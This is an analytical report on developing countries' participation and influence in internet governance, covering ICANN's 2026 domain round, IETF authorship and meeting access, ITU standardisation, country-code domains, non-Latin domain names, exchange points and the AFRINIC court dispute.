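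Very few applicants have come from Africa or Latin America. ICANN's *Comprehensive Report on Prospective and Pipeline Applicants* (2025) gives the regional figures for 2012, when an application cost $185,000. The 2026 figures are from CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026), which reports ICANN's 16 November count. The last column is from ICANN (2026).

| Region | Applications, 2012 | Applications, 2026 | Applicants approved for fee support, 2026 |
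|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (2012: South America) | 24 | 11 | 1 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 303 | 215 | 30 |
| Europe | 675 | 504 | 4 |
| North America | 911 | 864 | 14 |
| Total | 1,930 | 1,610 | 56 |

Africa's share rose from 0.9% to 1.0%, and North America's from 47% to 54%. EconoTimes' *ICANN Opens Comment Period for 1,606 Proposed Domain Endings* (2026) gives a total that is four lower, with the whole difference in Asia and the Pacific. ICANN has since marked its announcement as updated, which may explain the difference.

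In 2012 ICANN offered poorer applicants help with the application fee, but only three organisations applied for it and only one qualified, the Dot Kids Foundation, which wanted .kids. The rules discouraged small organisations that were unsure whether they qualified, because an applicant that asked for help and didn't meet the criteria was excluded from the whole round, with no appeal.

The base fee in 2026 was $227,000, roughly a hundred times Kenya's annual output per person. The new support scheme offered a discount of 75% to 85%, which still left $34,050 to $56,750 to pay, plus the cost of running a registry. The scheme also offered free professional advice and credit in auctions against rival applicants.

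Far more organisations applied for support this time than in 2012. ICANN's programme manager reported 75 applications at the deadline and called the change a marked improvement (Mancia, in *ASP Application Submission Deadline Totals*). The number later reached 78, of which ICANN approved 56. But it approved twice as many from North America as from Africa, and only one from Latin America and the Caribbean. Murphy (2026), in *Fifty-six orgs get 85% off their gTLD fees*, expected the GAC to ask about this regional imbalance.

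The regional counts miss some people because ICANN's statistics are based on where an organisation is incorporated. One approved applicant, whose founders are in the United States and Brazil, commented under Murphy's article that they had incorporated in the United States for legal certainty and easier access to philanthropic money. Their partly Brazilian project therefore appears as North American. The comment also helps explain the regional pattern, since a fee discount doesn't help applicants find scarce funders in their home countries.

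Low application numbers do not prove exclusion, either. Running a new domain ending is risky, and applicants withdrew 653 of the 1,930 applications from 2012. A Kenyan entrepreneur may sensibly decide that the country's existing ending, .ke, is enough. Still, ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) lists only seven applicants from Africa out of 481. The support scheme approved seven African organisations, so there might have been hardly any African applicants without it.

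When ICANN published the list of proposed domain endings in October, .agent had the most applications, with 13, including bids from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments have until 16 March 2027 to send early warnings about any name in the round. If the GAC then advises by consensus against a name, it must give its reasons, and the board will need ten votes to reject the advice.

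## Why did open meetings not give developing countries equal influence?

Anyone can join the IETF's work on the internet's core protocols, whereas applying to ICANN for a domain ending costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and only governments and similar bodies can join its governmental committee. Even so, by August 2024 only 22 of the IETF's published documents, or 0.24%, had authors from Africa, according to Africa IGF (2025), the continent's internet governance forum. Taking part can be free, but becoming influential takes years of engineering work, regular travel and good English. The employers that pay for this work and travel are mostly large companies in North America, Europe and East Asia.

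### How a draft becomes a standard

An engineer posts a draft. If a working group adopts it, members argue over it on a mailing list and at meetings, and the authors revise it until the chairs judge that the group has reached rough consensus. A steering group of "area directors" then reviews it, and the IETF publishes it as an RFC ("Request for Comments"), the series that contains its standards and related documents. Companies and network operators decide for themselves whether to use it.

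The IETF's guidance on consensus, RFC 7282, tells chairs to weigh the reasons for objections instead of counting supporters. If a hundred people support a draft and five oppose it because of a serious flaw that nobody has addressed, the group does not have rough consensus. In principle, an engineer in Lilongwe who finds such a flaw can hold up a draft that the world's largest equipment makers support. That could give the engineer more influence than one country's vote among 190.

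But the chairs are the first to judge whether the group has answered the objection. Area directors appoint the chairs, and a nominating committee picks the area directors. The committee's ten voting members are drawn by lottery from volunteers who have attended enough recent meetings, in person or online, or have enough experience as chairs or authors. People who already take part therefore choose the people who run the process.

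*The IETF is for Everyone* (Attoumani Mohamed, 2026), a proposal from the Comoros chapter of the Internet Society, states that people from outside North America and Europe hold 15% of leadership posts, but it gives no source. If the figure is right, the share for Africa and Latin America must be smaller, because the 15% includes Asia.

### Where the participants come from

Four counts give a rough picture. *Global Standards, Local Voices* (Silva, Silva and colleagues) compiled attendance records for nearly every meeting from 1986 to July 2025. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) counted RFC authors year by year. The IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* cover both draft and RFC authors over the five years to April 2024. The last column comes from an IETF survey sent to its mailing lists in December 2025.

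| Region | Attendance, 1986–2025 | RFC authors, 2020 | Draft and RFC authors, five years to 2024 | Survey respondents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 49.2% | 44% | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| Europe | 20.8% | 40% | 29.3% | 40.6% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 14% | 37.4% | 11.2% |
| Latin America (authors: South America) | 1.3% | about 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Africa | 0.9% | about 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. In the 2024 count, 42% of authors had an unknown location on at least some documents, and a person who moved could appear under two continents. The 2025 survey drew responses from only about 3% of the addresses it was sent to, so Africa's higher share there may reflect who chose to answer. It may also mean that many Africans follow the work without writing any of it. Still, Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and supplies at most about one participant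 in thirty on every measure. The IETF's *Statistics* page currently offers no authorship figures, which makes it harder to see whether authorship has changed since 2024.

Other newcomers did increase their share of authorship. McQuistin and colleagues found that North America's share of authors fell from 75% in 2001 to 44% in 2020, while Europe's and Asia's more than doubled. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, employed almost none of the authors before 2005 but nearly one in ten by 2018.

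Developing countries also differ greatly in how many standards authors they have. In the 2024 figures, the IETF listed 112 authors from India, five from South Africa, four from Uganda and one each from Kenya and Indonesia. India probably owes much of its lead to the engineering offices that equipment makers run there. The open process did let new countries in when they had employers willing to pay engineers to write standards.

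### Travel and visas

IETF Administration LLC, the company that organises the meetings, argues that the meeting fee is the only possible monetary cost of taking part, and it waives the fee for remote participants without asking why. The IETF reported 672 remote registrations for the July 2026 meeting in Vienna, 397 of them with a waiver. The argument is close to true for people who take part from home.

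Free remote access, which the IETF introduced in November 2015, did little to change where participants came from. *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (Andrade, Braga and colleagues, 2018) found that the vast majority of remote participants in the meetings that followed came from North America, Asia and Europe, like those attending in person.

Remote participants also miss what happens between sessions. Research ICT Africa's *Mapping African Digital Infrastructures (Part 3)* (2022) drew on interviews with four active African participants, who said that much of the interaction happens in the hallway. There, a newcomer can meet the chairs and learn why one group of engineers dislikes another's design. This is a small sample, but Attoumani Mohamed reports the same complaint from regional discussions across Africa.

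Where a meeting is held affects who can join its hallway conversations. The IETF rotates its meetings among North America, Europe and Asia, under a policy meant to share the burden of travel among existing participants. It has met once in South America, in Buenos Aires in 2016, and never in Africa, and its schedule to the end of 2028 includes neither continent. Regions with few participants therefore get few meetings, which helps keep their participation low, because hosting brings in new people. Silva and colleagues found that attendance from Europe, Oceania, Asia and Latin America first peaked in each case when the region hosted a meeting. The UN's Internet Governance Forum shows a similar effect. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, reports that Africans made up 44% of participants when the Forum met in Ethiopia in 2022 and 8% when it met in Japan the next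 year.

Even participants who can afford to travel may be refused visas. In March 2025 Andrew Alston, an IETF participant, asked the leadership whether it would move the November 2026 meeting out of San Francisco. He pointed out that 22 of the 43 countries on a reported US list of planned travel restrictions were African. IETF Administration LLC (2025) decided in May to keep the venue.

IETF Administration LLC defended the choice of San Francisco by saying that as many people had written in favour of it as against it, and that border officials had detained or refused only a small proportion of travellers. IETF policy is to spread venues so that entry problems do not always affect the same people, but the company acknowledged that participants from some countries, mainly in Africa and Asia, regularly report onerous visa processes and difficult treatment at borders.

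### Time, language and reputation

Writing a standard also takes a lot of time. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median RFC published in 2020 took 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 days in 2001. Regular participants in the IETF's 2025 survey reported spending a median of six hours a week on its work (IETF, 2026). An engineer who spent six hours a week on one standard for 1,170 days would work on it for about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work.

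Someone has to pay for those hours. Nearly 64% of survey respondents were corporate employees. Few companies in Malawi or Bolivia design network equipment, so few have a commercial reason to pay an engineer for this work. A university could pay instead, but Attoumani Mohamed reports that promotion committees in developing regions often give academics no credit for an RFC, so a lecturer may sensibly spend the 1,000 hours on journal articles.

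The work is in English, often American English, and requires a lot of reading. People sent almost 144,000 messages to IETF mailing lists in 2025. Research ICT Africa advises newcomers to read the current draft and the group's past discussion before joining in, which is hard even for native speakers. Newcomers in the IETF's survey rated the time needed for reading and the complexity of the process as "very poor".

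Experienced participants have an advantage. McQuistin and colleagues studied 2.4 million emails and found that senior contributors, those active for five years or more, wrote mostly to each other. Nearly 65% of senior authors heard from more than ten senior colleagues, while nearly 55% of junior authors heard from fewer than ten. Most RFCs had at least one author with more than ten years' experience. This partly reflects good judgement, since people who have designed working protocols deserve a hearing. About 30% of each year's authors had never written an RFC before, so newcomers are not shut out. But RFCs tend to have both junior and senior authors, so a newcomer has a better chance with an established co-author, who is easier to find in person.

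### Who chooses the problems

An IETF working group takes on a problem when enough people want to write drafts about it and somebody intends to build the result; no central authority sets the agenda. Engineers at equipment makers and large internet companies often meet both conditions. The ten most common employers accounted for 25.6% of RFC authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020, with Cisco alone at about 12%. Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, followed 73,764 people from 2001 to 2023 and found that the range of organisations involved grew at first, then levelled off or shrank.

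IETF participants formally speak only for themselves, but they have doubts about whether this is true in practice. In the IETF's survey, the statement that people contribute as individuals rather than for their employer has received the lowest score of any statement about working groups for four years running.

Even when no company behaves badly, a protocol may work well on fast connections but waste data on slow ones billed by the megabyte. An engineer in Kampala may be the first to notice, but a fix needs someone with 1,000 hours to spare and a manufacturer willing to build it. The IETF's sister research organisation has a group on extending internet access to everyone, but research groups do not write IETF standards.

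The same pattern appears at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for browsers. *(Lack Of) Representation of Non Western World in process of creation* (2016) examined 472 emails about a proposal to let browsers play copy-protected video. The 48 people who wrote them all came from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, with none from Africa, Asia or South America. This debate was unusually heated, so participants in the W3C's other work may be more varied.

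### What the participation studies found

Researchers had described many of these obstacles by 2002, when the "Louder Voices" study, for the British government and a G8 task force, assessed how well developing countries took part in the ITU, the World Trade Organization and ICANN. The researchers interviewed participants, examined policy disputes and wrote case studies of Brazil, India, Nepal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia. According to Souter's summary in *Whose Summit?* (2007), developing countries usually attended ITU and World Trade Organization meetings but had very little presence in the voluntary and private bodies that were setting internet standards.

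The people consulted agreed that governments had to strengthen policymaking at home before they could be effective abroad. Ministries did not coordinate with each other, prepared poorly for meetings and left out engineers and companies that understood the subject. International organisations made this worse by meeting often and in distant places, and by making information hard to obtain. Lower travel costs would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

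David Souter, who coordinated that study, then tested its conclusions against the UN summit on the information society. He and a colleague observed the negotiations, handed out questionnaires, conducted about forty long interviews and commissioned case studies of Bangladesh, Ecuador, Ethiopia, India and Kenya. Developing countries took part much more fully in the summit than in other bodies on communications technology. But the summit made few significant decisions, so rich countries often sent less senior people. Souter concluded that the experience had not equipped smaller countries to do better in the permanent organisations.

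The delegations also had the wrong mix of skills for internet policy. Global Information Society Watch's *WSIS*, a shorter account of the same research, says they were mostly diplomats and telecoms officials, with few people from the internet industry. Larger developing countries used the argument over internet governance to assert themselves, while the smallest cared more about how to pay for infrastructure. Policymaking at home was generally weak too, except in Kenya, where companies and civil society groups formed an alliance that influenced national policy.

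Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte surveyed more than 450 people involved in ICANN for *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (2022). Many saw large inequalities of influence between regions and language groups, among others, and thought them a problem. Yet these perceptions had little connection with how legitimate they considered ICANN. One explanation is that participants value other things about it, such as its technical results. But the survey covered people who had stayed, and people from developing countries who gave up after one meeting might have answered differently.

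### What paying for people to attend achieved

The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, ran a fellowship from 2006 to 2019 that paid for people from under-represented regions to attend IETF meetings. Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, added its own travel grants in 2014. Silva and colleagues found that Brazilian attendance peaked while these programmes were running, with 23 people attending in person at Buenos Aires.

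It is hard to tell how much of the increase in Brazilian participation came from the fellowships alone, although they have been called decisive. During the same years, a meeting was held closer to Brazil than any before it, and two Brazilian universities organised groups to follow sessions remotely. Still, money clearly matters. When CGI.br resumed funding participants for the Montreal meeting in November 2025, it supported 18 of the 25 Brazilians who took part, in person or online.

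African attendance also rose for a time, overtaking Latin America's between 2012 and 2016, and then fell back. *Working with Universities to boost the participation of Africans in the IETF* (Bekele, 2016) described African participation until then as almost non-existent, even though the Internet Society had been paying for fellows for a decade. Bekele, who ran the Society's Africa bureau, wanted universities to take the lead, presumably because they could keep people involved between meetings.

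These figures measure presence rather than influence. Evidence of influence would include a fellow's objection changing a draft, a fellow writing a standard, or a former fellow becoming a chair. In slides presented in March 2026, Silva and colleagues leave whether attendance leads to authorship for future work. African authorship has grown slowly: Research ICT Africa counted 15 RFCs with African authors in January 2022, about 0.16% of the total, compared with the 22 reported in 2024. Nobody has shown how many of the additional documents came from former fellows.

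ICANN has run a similar fellowship since 2007, and some former fellows have gone on to hold positions in its community. Judging the programme would also require knowing how many fellows left after a meeting or two, and how many of the successful ones would have become involved without it. For example, an engineer whose employer already supports ICANN work is more likely both to apply for a fellowship and to stay.

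In Latin America, the most frequent IETF attendees have come from organisations with their own income. Brazil's domain registry, NIC.br, has nearly 190 recorded attendances, and LACNIC, the regional address registry, has 141. Both can send the same engineer year after year, which a one-off travel grant cannot fund.

### Why many governments preferred the ITU

Telecoms ministry officials know how the ITU works. Governments send delegations with instructions, interpreters cover the major sessions in six languages, and each country has an equal vote. At the IETF, the same officials have to speak as individuals. Participants in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* identified this as one of the main difficulties for governments, along with speaking openly about a policy that is still being developed. The Internet Society has introduced more than 300 policymakers to the IETF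 over a decade, but a short visit does not change what their ministries allow them to say.

The ITU also tried to close what it calls the "standardization gap" between rich and poor countries. Its programme, begun in the early 2000s, funds delegates, trains them to write and defend proposals, and supports regional groups where African regulators, for example, can agree on a position before a global meeting. This does more than paying for travel, because a delegate who arrives with a joint text has a better chance of changing the result.

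Equal votes give countries limited influence over ITU technical standards, because members adopt most of them by consensus, without a formal vote, and company engineers write much of the text. The finished standards are voluntary unless a government makes them law. At the ITU too, countries with large equipment makers can submit many more detailed proposals than countries without them.

### Huawei's "New IP"

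In September 2019, Huawei and Chinese partners, including state-owned telecoms operators and a government ministry, proposed that the ITU begin work on "New IP", a successor to the Internet Protocol (the basic rules for addressing and delivering data). Huawei argued that the existing protocol would not meet future needs such as remote surgery, which requires data to arrive within a guaranteed time, and that it linked very different networks, such as satellites and factory sensors, poorly.

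The IETF replied in 2020 that engineers were already extending existing protocols to meet such needs. It warned that a separate design could duplicate this work and produce networks that could not communicate with each other. Western governments and civil society groups feared that the new protocol would make it easier for a state to monitor users or cut them off. Huawei said the plan was purely technical. ITU members did not agree to take up the plan, although related ideas returned under other names.

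Developing countries had reasons to listen to Huawei. It had built much of Africa's mobile infrastructure, often with Chinese loans, and it brought its proposal to an organisation where their governments had equal standing. With enough support, they could in principle have pushed for the work to begin, as a majority had passed the Dubai treaty. But few of them had engineers with the time to check whether remote surgery needed a new protocol, or what powers the design would give a network operator, so most would have had to choose between the judgment of Huawei's engineers and that of Cisco's.

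A majority vote also could not have made the protocol useful, because manufacturers would still have had to build it into phones and routers, and operators would have had to install it while keeping the old internet working. A country that adopted it alone might have become more dependent on the one company that sold the equipment. Votes would have helped developing countries more if those countries could have proposed their own design, or at least their own list of requirements.

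### Standards that work

Defenders of the IETF reply that its job is to produce good protocols, and that it does. McQuistin and colleagues call the process "remarkably effective" because many of its protocols are in widespread use, though they add that plenty of RFCs are never widely adopted. One co-author chaired the IETF's sister research organisation, but the internet's growth on these protocols from a research network to billions of users is good evidence for the claim. Developing countries benefit too, because anyone may read and use the standards for free.

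In the IETF's 2025 survey, participants rated it above other standards bodies on every attribute. The survey went to the IETF's own mailing lists, so this result is hardly surprising, but respondents did criticise the slow pace of its work. Choosing engineers by nationality would also be dangerous if it meant losing people who can spot a security flaw. Attoumani Mohamed answers in a proposal that wider participation would improve standards by bringing in more unusual cases, such as networks with intermittent power. This is plausible, but the proposal does not measure the effect.

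The defence is most convincing when everyone wants the same thing from a protocol. A test can show whether data arrives intact, and the tester's nationality hardly matters. The defence is less convincing when a standard suits some users better than others. Domain names, for instance, long worked only in unaccented Latin letters, which caused no difficulty for the Americans who designed them. In the W3C's dispute over copy-protected video, engineers could establish whether the system worked, but they had no special authority to decide how much control film studios should have over what people do with their own computers. The W3C adopted the standard in 2017, after a contested vote of its fee-paying members.

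## Where did developing countries gain lasting control?

Developing countries have gained lasting authority over the parts of the internet they could run themselves. They took charge of their own country-code domains, helped write the rules for domain names in their own scripts, and built exchange points that keep domestic traffic within the country. Latin America and Africa also set up their own IP address registries. The Latin American registry has been stable, but the African one has been in court since 2021 over a dispute with one company and could still be dissolved as a result.

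### Country-code domains

In the 1980s and early 1990s Jon Postel, the American computer scientist who kept the list of top-level domains, gave country domains to people able to run them, often university engineers. Some lived abroad, such as Randy Bush, an American who looked after the technical side of several African domains, including Kenya's. Postel's 1994 policy, RFC 1591, described the manager of a country domain as a trustee for the people who used it. A transfer needed the agreement of both the old manager and the new one.

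This last rule gave volunteers a strong position when governments became interested in the domains. Mike Lawrie had run South Africa's .za since his days at Rhodes University. In 2002 Parliament passed a law giving the domain to a new .za Domain Name Authority, with a board appointed by a minister. Lawrie feared that the state would mismanage .za and moved the master copy of its records to an undisclosed place abroad. The government still needed his cooperation and ICANN's for an orderly transfer. After negotiations, ICANN assigned .za to the new authority about two years later.

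The engineers kept a role. The authority is a non-profit that any South African citizen may join, and the organisation that already ran .co.za, which has most of the country's names, continued to run it. That organisation is now ZA Central Registry, which the African Union later chose to operate .africa. Kenya took a similar route in 2002, when .ke moved to KENIC, a non-profit that the government, internet companies and user groups set up together.

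The manager of a country domain decides who may register a name, what it costs and how to settle disputes. ICANN's policies for country domains bind only the managers who join its country-code group, and they do not override national law. ICANN still checks requests to change a country domain's entry in the root zone but, unlike for .africa, it does not write the registry's rules.

Control also brings in money. Brazil's .br has more than five million names, each costing about 40 reais (roughly $7) a year. The fees support the registry, NIC.br, which pays for a computer security team, internet exchange points and the engineers it sends to the IETF. This income helps explain why Brazil has been able to take part so steadily in other internet bodies, though few developing countries have a market that large.

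In Tunis in 2005, governments agreed that countries should stay out of decisions about each other's domains. This rule supported these arrangements but did not create them, since South Africa and Kenya had both acted earlier. It is also a political promise that no court enforces, and Iran, Syria and North Korea depended on American judges to keep their domains. In 2014, families who had won American judgments against the three countries over terrorist attacks tried to make ICANN hand over .ir, .sy and .kp as payment. An American appeals court refused in 2016, mainly because a seizure would have harmed other people who relied on the domain name system.

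The Tunis rule also does little for a country in dispute with a private manager. An American entrepreneur set up the organisation that obtained .nu, the domain of the Pacific island of Niue, in 1997. *Nu* means "now" in Swedish, so the names sold well in Sweden. Niue's government has been trying to recover the domain for more than twenty years, and the requirement for the existing manager's consent makes this harder. Mali and Gabon kept formal authority over their domains but had a Dutch company run them. The company gave names away for free, many of them to spammers and fraudsters, and both countries took back the operation of their domains in 2023.

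Local control can also mean control by an unaccountable government. In 2010 Libya's registry took down a link-shortening site under .ly because it believed the site's content violated Libyan and Islamic law.

### Names in other scripts

When domain names could contain only Latin letters, someone in Cairo who read only Arabic had to copy foreign characters to reach an Egyptian newspaper's website.

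In 1998 Tan Tin Wee and colleagues at the National University of Singapore built a system for looking up domain names written in scripts such as Chinese and Tamil. They developed an idea that Martin Dürst, then in Zurich, had proposed two years earlier, and tested it with partners across Asia. The IETF formed a working group on the subject in 2000 and published a standard in 2003.

Under this standard, a browser converts each non-Latin name into a string of ordinary letters and digits, then looks up that string. For instance, it turns مصر, the Arabic name of Egypt, into "xn--wgbh1c". Nobody had to persuade the operators of the world's name servers to replace their equipment, but every browser, email program and web form needed an update to perform the conversion.

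The technology for country domains in non-Latin scripts was ready seven years before the first ones appeared, but ICANN still had to decide who could have which name. In 2006, without waiting for ICANN, China promoted Chinese-character domain endings that worked through servers inside the country. This gave ICANN a reason to hurry, because if other countries had done the same, one address might have led to different places, or nowhere, depending on where a person typed it.

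In November 2009 ICANN opened a fast track for countries whose official languages use non-Latin scripts to apply for domain endings in those scripts. Each ending had to represent the country's name and have its government's support. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received the first three, all in Arabic script, in May 2010. By December 2024 there were 151 non-Latin top-level domains in 37 languages and 23 scripts, ICANN's chief executive said in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #61 WSIS to WSIS+20* (2024).

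ICANN could not have written the rules for these names without people who read the scripts. For example, Arabic and Persian keyboards produce different codes for the letter *kaf*, but the two versions look the same at the beginning or in the middle of a word. If two companies could register names that differed only in that code, one could impersonate the other, and a Pakistani user might reach the wrong site even after typing the name correctly. Amharic has several letters that speakers pronounce alike and often use interchangeably, but some of those letters have distinct sounds in Tigrinya, which uses the same script. A rule that suits Amharic readers can therefore cause problems for Tigrinya readers.

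From 2013, ICANN asked volunteer panels of linguists, engineers and registry staff to write rules for each script, listing the permitted characters and the names that should count as equivalent. Indian, Nepali, Bangladeshi and Sri Lankan experts worked on South Asian scripts, and Ethiopian experts worked on the Ethiopic script. A separate panel of specialists, under contract to ICANN, checked whether each proposal was safe for the root as a whole. It could reject a proposal but not rewrite it. Script communities did not have control, but they had more than an advisory role because they wrote the rules and ICANN could not easily replace them.

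Software support has lagged behind. Many websites still reject valid non-Latin addresses because their programmers assumed that every address uses Latin letters. Email is harder to fix because the conversion works only for the part of an address after the @ sign. For the part before it, mail servers along the route may need to handle the script directly, and a Thai company that gives its staff Thai addresses can't upgrade its customers' servers. Only about 1% of the world's registered names use other scripts, so software companies have little commercial reason to fix the remaining faults, and the faults discourage people from registering such names.

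### Keeping traffic at home

Developing countries also objected to paying for international traffic in both directions. In the late 1990s, their internet providers and some Asia-Pacific operators asked networks in rich countries to share the cost. In October 2000, ITU members adopted Recommendation D.50, under which providers on an international link should negotiate terms and consider compensating each other for things such as traffic flow and transmission costs.

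The recommendation was voluntary and gave no formula for the payments. The United States refused to apply it. American operators argued that small networks paid large ones everywhere, including inside the United States, and that the market should set the price. They described commercial practice fairly, but this didn't help a Kenyan provider with few suppliers to choose from. It would have needed each large foreign network to agree to a better contract, and none was obliged to.

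Some of the cost came from traffic that left Africa unnecessarily. If two Nairobi providers had no direct connection, an email between their customers might travel to Europe or America and back, at both providers' expense. An internet exchange point, which is essentially a room with a switch that passes data between the networks connected to it, can keep that traffic local.

Kenyan providers opened an internet exchange in late 2000. Telkom Kenya, the state telephone company, was the main objector and said the exchange infringed its monopoly. The regulator closed the exchange within weeks. After about a year of argument, including an appeal, the providers obtained a licence, and the exchange reopened in early 2002. Nigeria's exchange opened in 2006 with the support of the country's regulator.

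The consultancy Analysys Mason's *Assessment of the impact of Internet Exchange Points* (2012) found that exchanges had cut the delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 in Kenya, and from 200–400 to 2–10 in Nigeria. Kende (2020) studied both countries again for the Internet Society in *Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem*. The table combines the two studies, with the 2012 savings taken from Analysys Mason's *IXPs' impact on the Internet ecosystem in emerging markets* for Kenya and from Condia (2020), a Nigerian technology site, for Nigeria.

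| | Kenya, 2012 | Kenya, 2020 | Nigeria, 2012 | Nigeria, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic (gigabits per second) | 1 | 19 | 0.3 | 125 |
| Savings per year | almost $1.5 million | $6 million | $1.08 million | $40 million |
| Savings per gigabit per second of peak traffic | about $1.5 million | about $320,000 | about $3.6 million | $320,000 |

The last row, calculated by simple division, helps explain why Kenya's traffic grew nineteenfold while its savings only quadrupled. International capacity had become much cheaper, largely because of new undersea cables, so keeping each unit of traffic in the country saved less money. Exchange points produced the savings in the table, but they account for only part of the fall in the cost of internet access.

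The share of traffic exchanged locally in Kenya and Nigeria rose from 30% in 2012 to 70% in 2020, short of the 80% target, according to the Internet Society. Much of this local traffic is foreign content, because companies such as Google place copies of popular videos and pages on servers near African users. A viewer in Nairobi therefore gets faster and cheaper video, but an American company still decides what to store on those servers. Condia reported that Kenyan and Nigerian content was still mostly hosted abroad in 2012, and that hosting more of it locally was the next step.

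### What made these gains last

Developing countries gained lasting control over the parts of the internet they could change without changing them for everyone else. Kenya can alter the rules for its .ke domain without affecting Brazil, and operators in Lagos can install a network switch without needing a new protocol. Oversight of the domain name system's root was different because all countries share one root, so any decision about who supervised it applied to all of them.

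Local people also had skills that outsiders could not easily replace. South Africa's engineers already ran .za, and Ethiopia's linguists knew which letters readers there confused. These skills made them useful to both ICANN and their governments.

Those already in control still had to agree to some changes, but usually only once. Lawrie had to hand over .za and Telkom Kenya had to tolerate the exchange, but neither had to approve each later decision. By contrast, D.50 would have needed foreign networks to consent to each contract. Non-Latin domain names fall in between because ICANN has added them to the root, but their usefulness still depends on thousands of software makers, which is probably why progress has been slower.

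Each regional registry had all three advantages: its own stock of addresses, engineers who knew the region's networks, and freedom to set its own policy. Yet their histories have been very different.

### Two regional registries

Until 2002, the registry in the United States distributed IP addresses in Latin America. African networks had to apply to registries in America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. ICANN recognised LACNIC, the Latin American registry, in 2002 and AFRINIC, the African registry, in 2005. Network operators in each region could then write rules to suit their own conditions.

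Those rules mattered because IPv4, the older addressing system, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The newer system, IPv6, has practically no limit, but many networks still need IPv4 to reach the whole internet. LACNIC began limiting each allocation to 1,024 addresses when its stock ran low in 2014. From 2017 it kept the remaining addresses for organisations that had never received any, and these lasted until 2020. A new internet provider in rural Bolivia could get enough addresses to start a business, even though large companies elsewhere would have paid more for them.

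*AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute based on nine interviews and on documents, recounts that African professionals had been planning their own registry since a 1998 meeting in Cotonou, Benin. One interviewee explains that limiting addresses to use in Africa was meant to keep them affordable there. By 2015, AFRINIC was the only registry that could still freely allocate IPv4 addresses. Prices were low in Africa and rising elsewhere, which made the remaining addresses very attractive to anyone who could obtain them there and lease or sell them elsewhere.

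### How one dispute paralysed AFRINIC

AFRINIC gave 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles and run by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. It did so in four blocks, starting in July 2013, according to *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, a CircleID article by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus. At an illustrative price of $20 each, the disputed addresses would be worth about $126 million. That is about twenty times the $6.3 million in revenue that AFRINIC's published accounts show for 2025.

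In 2021 AFRINIC moved to end Cloud Innovation's membership and reclaim the addresses, saying the company had broken its agreement. Cloud Innovation went to court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is incorporated, and obtained orders that stopped the recovery and, for a time, froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. Barhoumi and colleagues cite a 2022 judgment in which the court described at least nine requests for injunctions and considered whether they were an abuse of process.

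The lawsuits reflect a disagreement about how much control registries should have over addresses. In *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, Lu argues that registries should keep accurate records of addresses without controlling who owns them or where they go. If a network in Asia values an address more than one in Africa does, a sale can benefit both sides. But an African provider that needs the address later must pay the world price, which AFRINIC's members had adopted policies to avoid. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* reports measurements that link Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses found in use outside the continent. Use abroad does not by itself prove a breach of contract, and the courts must decide whether there was one.

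The litigation left AFRINIC without a working board from 2022. ISPA's *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025), a briefing from South Africa's association of internet providers, records that in September 2023 a court appointed a receiver to run the registry, and in February 2025 it replaced him with Gowtamsingh Dabee. The receiver's main task was to hold an election.

The first attempt to hold an election failed. Opponents of the process asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to intervene, partly because the official companies register had briefly listed Cloud Innovation as a full member of AFRINIC. The court dismissed the challenges on 19 June 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). Members voted on 23 June, but the receiver annulled the election after suspicions arose over powers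 of attorney, which let one person vote on behalf of another organisation. ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025) says the court then gave him until 30 September to hold another election.

In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that a court-supervised liquidation would protect the networks that depended on the registry. The company had a legal right to ask, but it was proposing to close the region's only registry while holding a large share of its addresses. Lindqvist (2025), ICANN's chief executive, wrote to the receiver and a Mauritian minister that Cloud Innovation's chief executive funded a media outlet covering the case, and urged members to examine their sources carefully.

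Members finally elected a board in September 2025. The NRO (2025), the body through which the five registries work together, welcomed the result in a letter to the Mauritian prime minister. AFRINIC told members in March 2026 that turnout had been unprecedented, but that Cloud Innovation was contesting the directors' appointment, opposing the receiver's discharge and objecting to a review of the bylaws. AFRINIC put its own legal costs in the millions of dollars. This is one party's account, but the receiver has clearly remained involved, since the board needed the receiver's consent to appoint Mike Silber, a South African lawyer, as chief executive from January 2027, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026). Silber previously served on the boards of ICANN and the .za authority.

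The dispute over membership resumed in October 2026, when Cloud Innovation's name reappeared on the companies register. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, explains that such an entry can carry the right to vote and appoint directors under company law. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025. AFRINIC cites a ruling from eight days later that described the company only as a "resource member", meaning an organisation that holds addresses. It has demanded that the registrar remove the name.

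The request to dissolve AFRINIC is still pending. Vitus, citing a judge he does not name, reports that the court is expected to hear it in February 2027, but says he found no published order setting the date.

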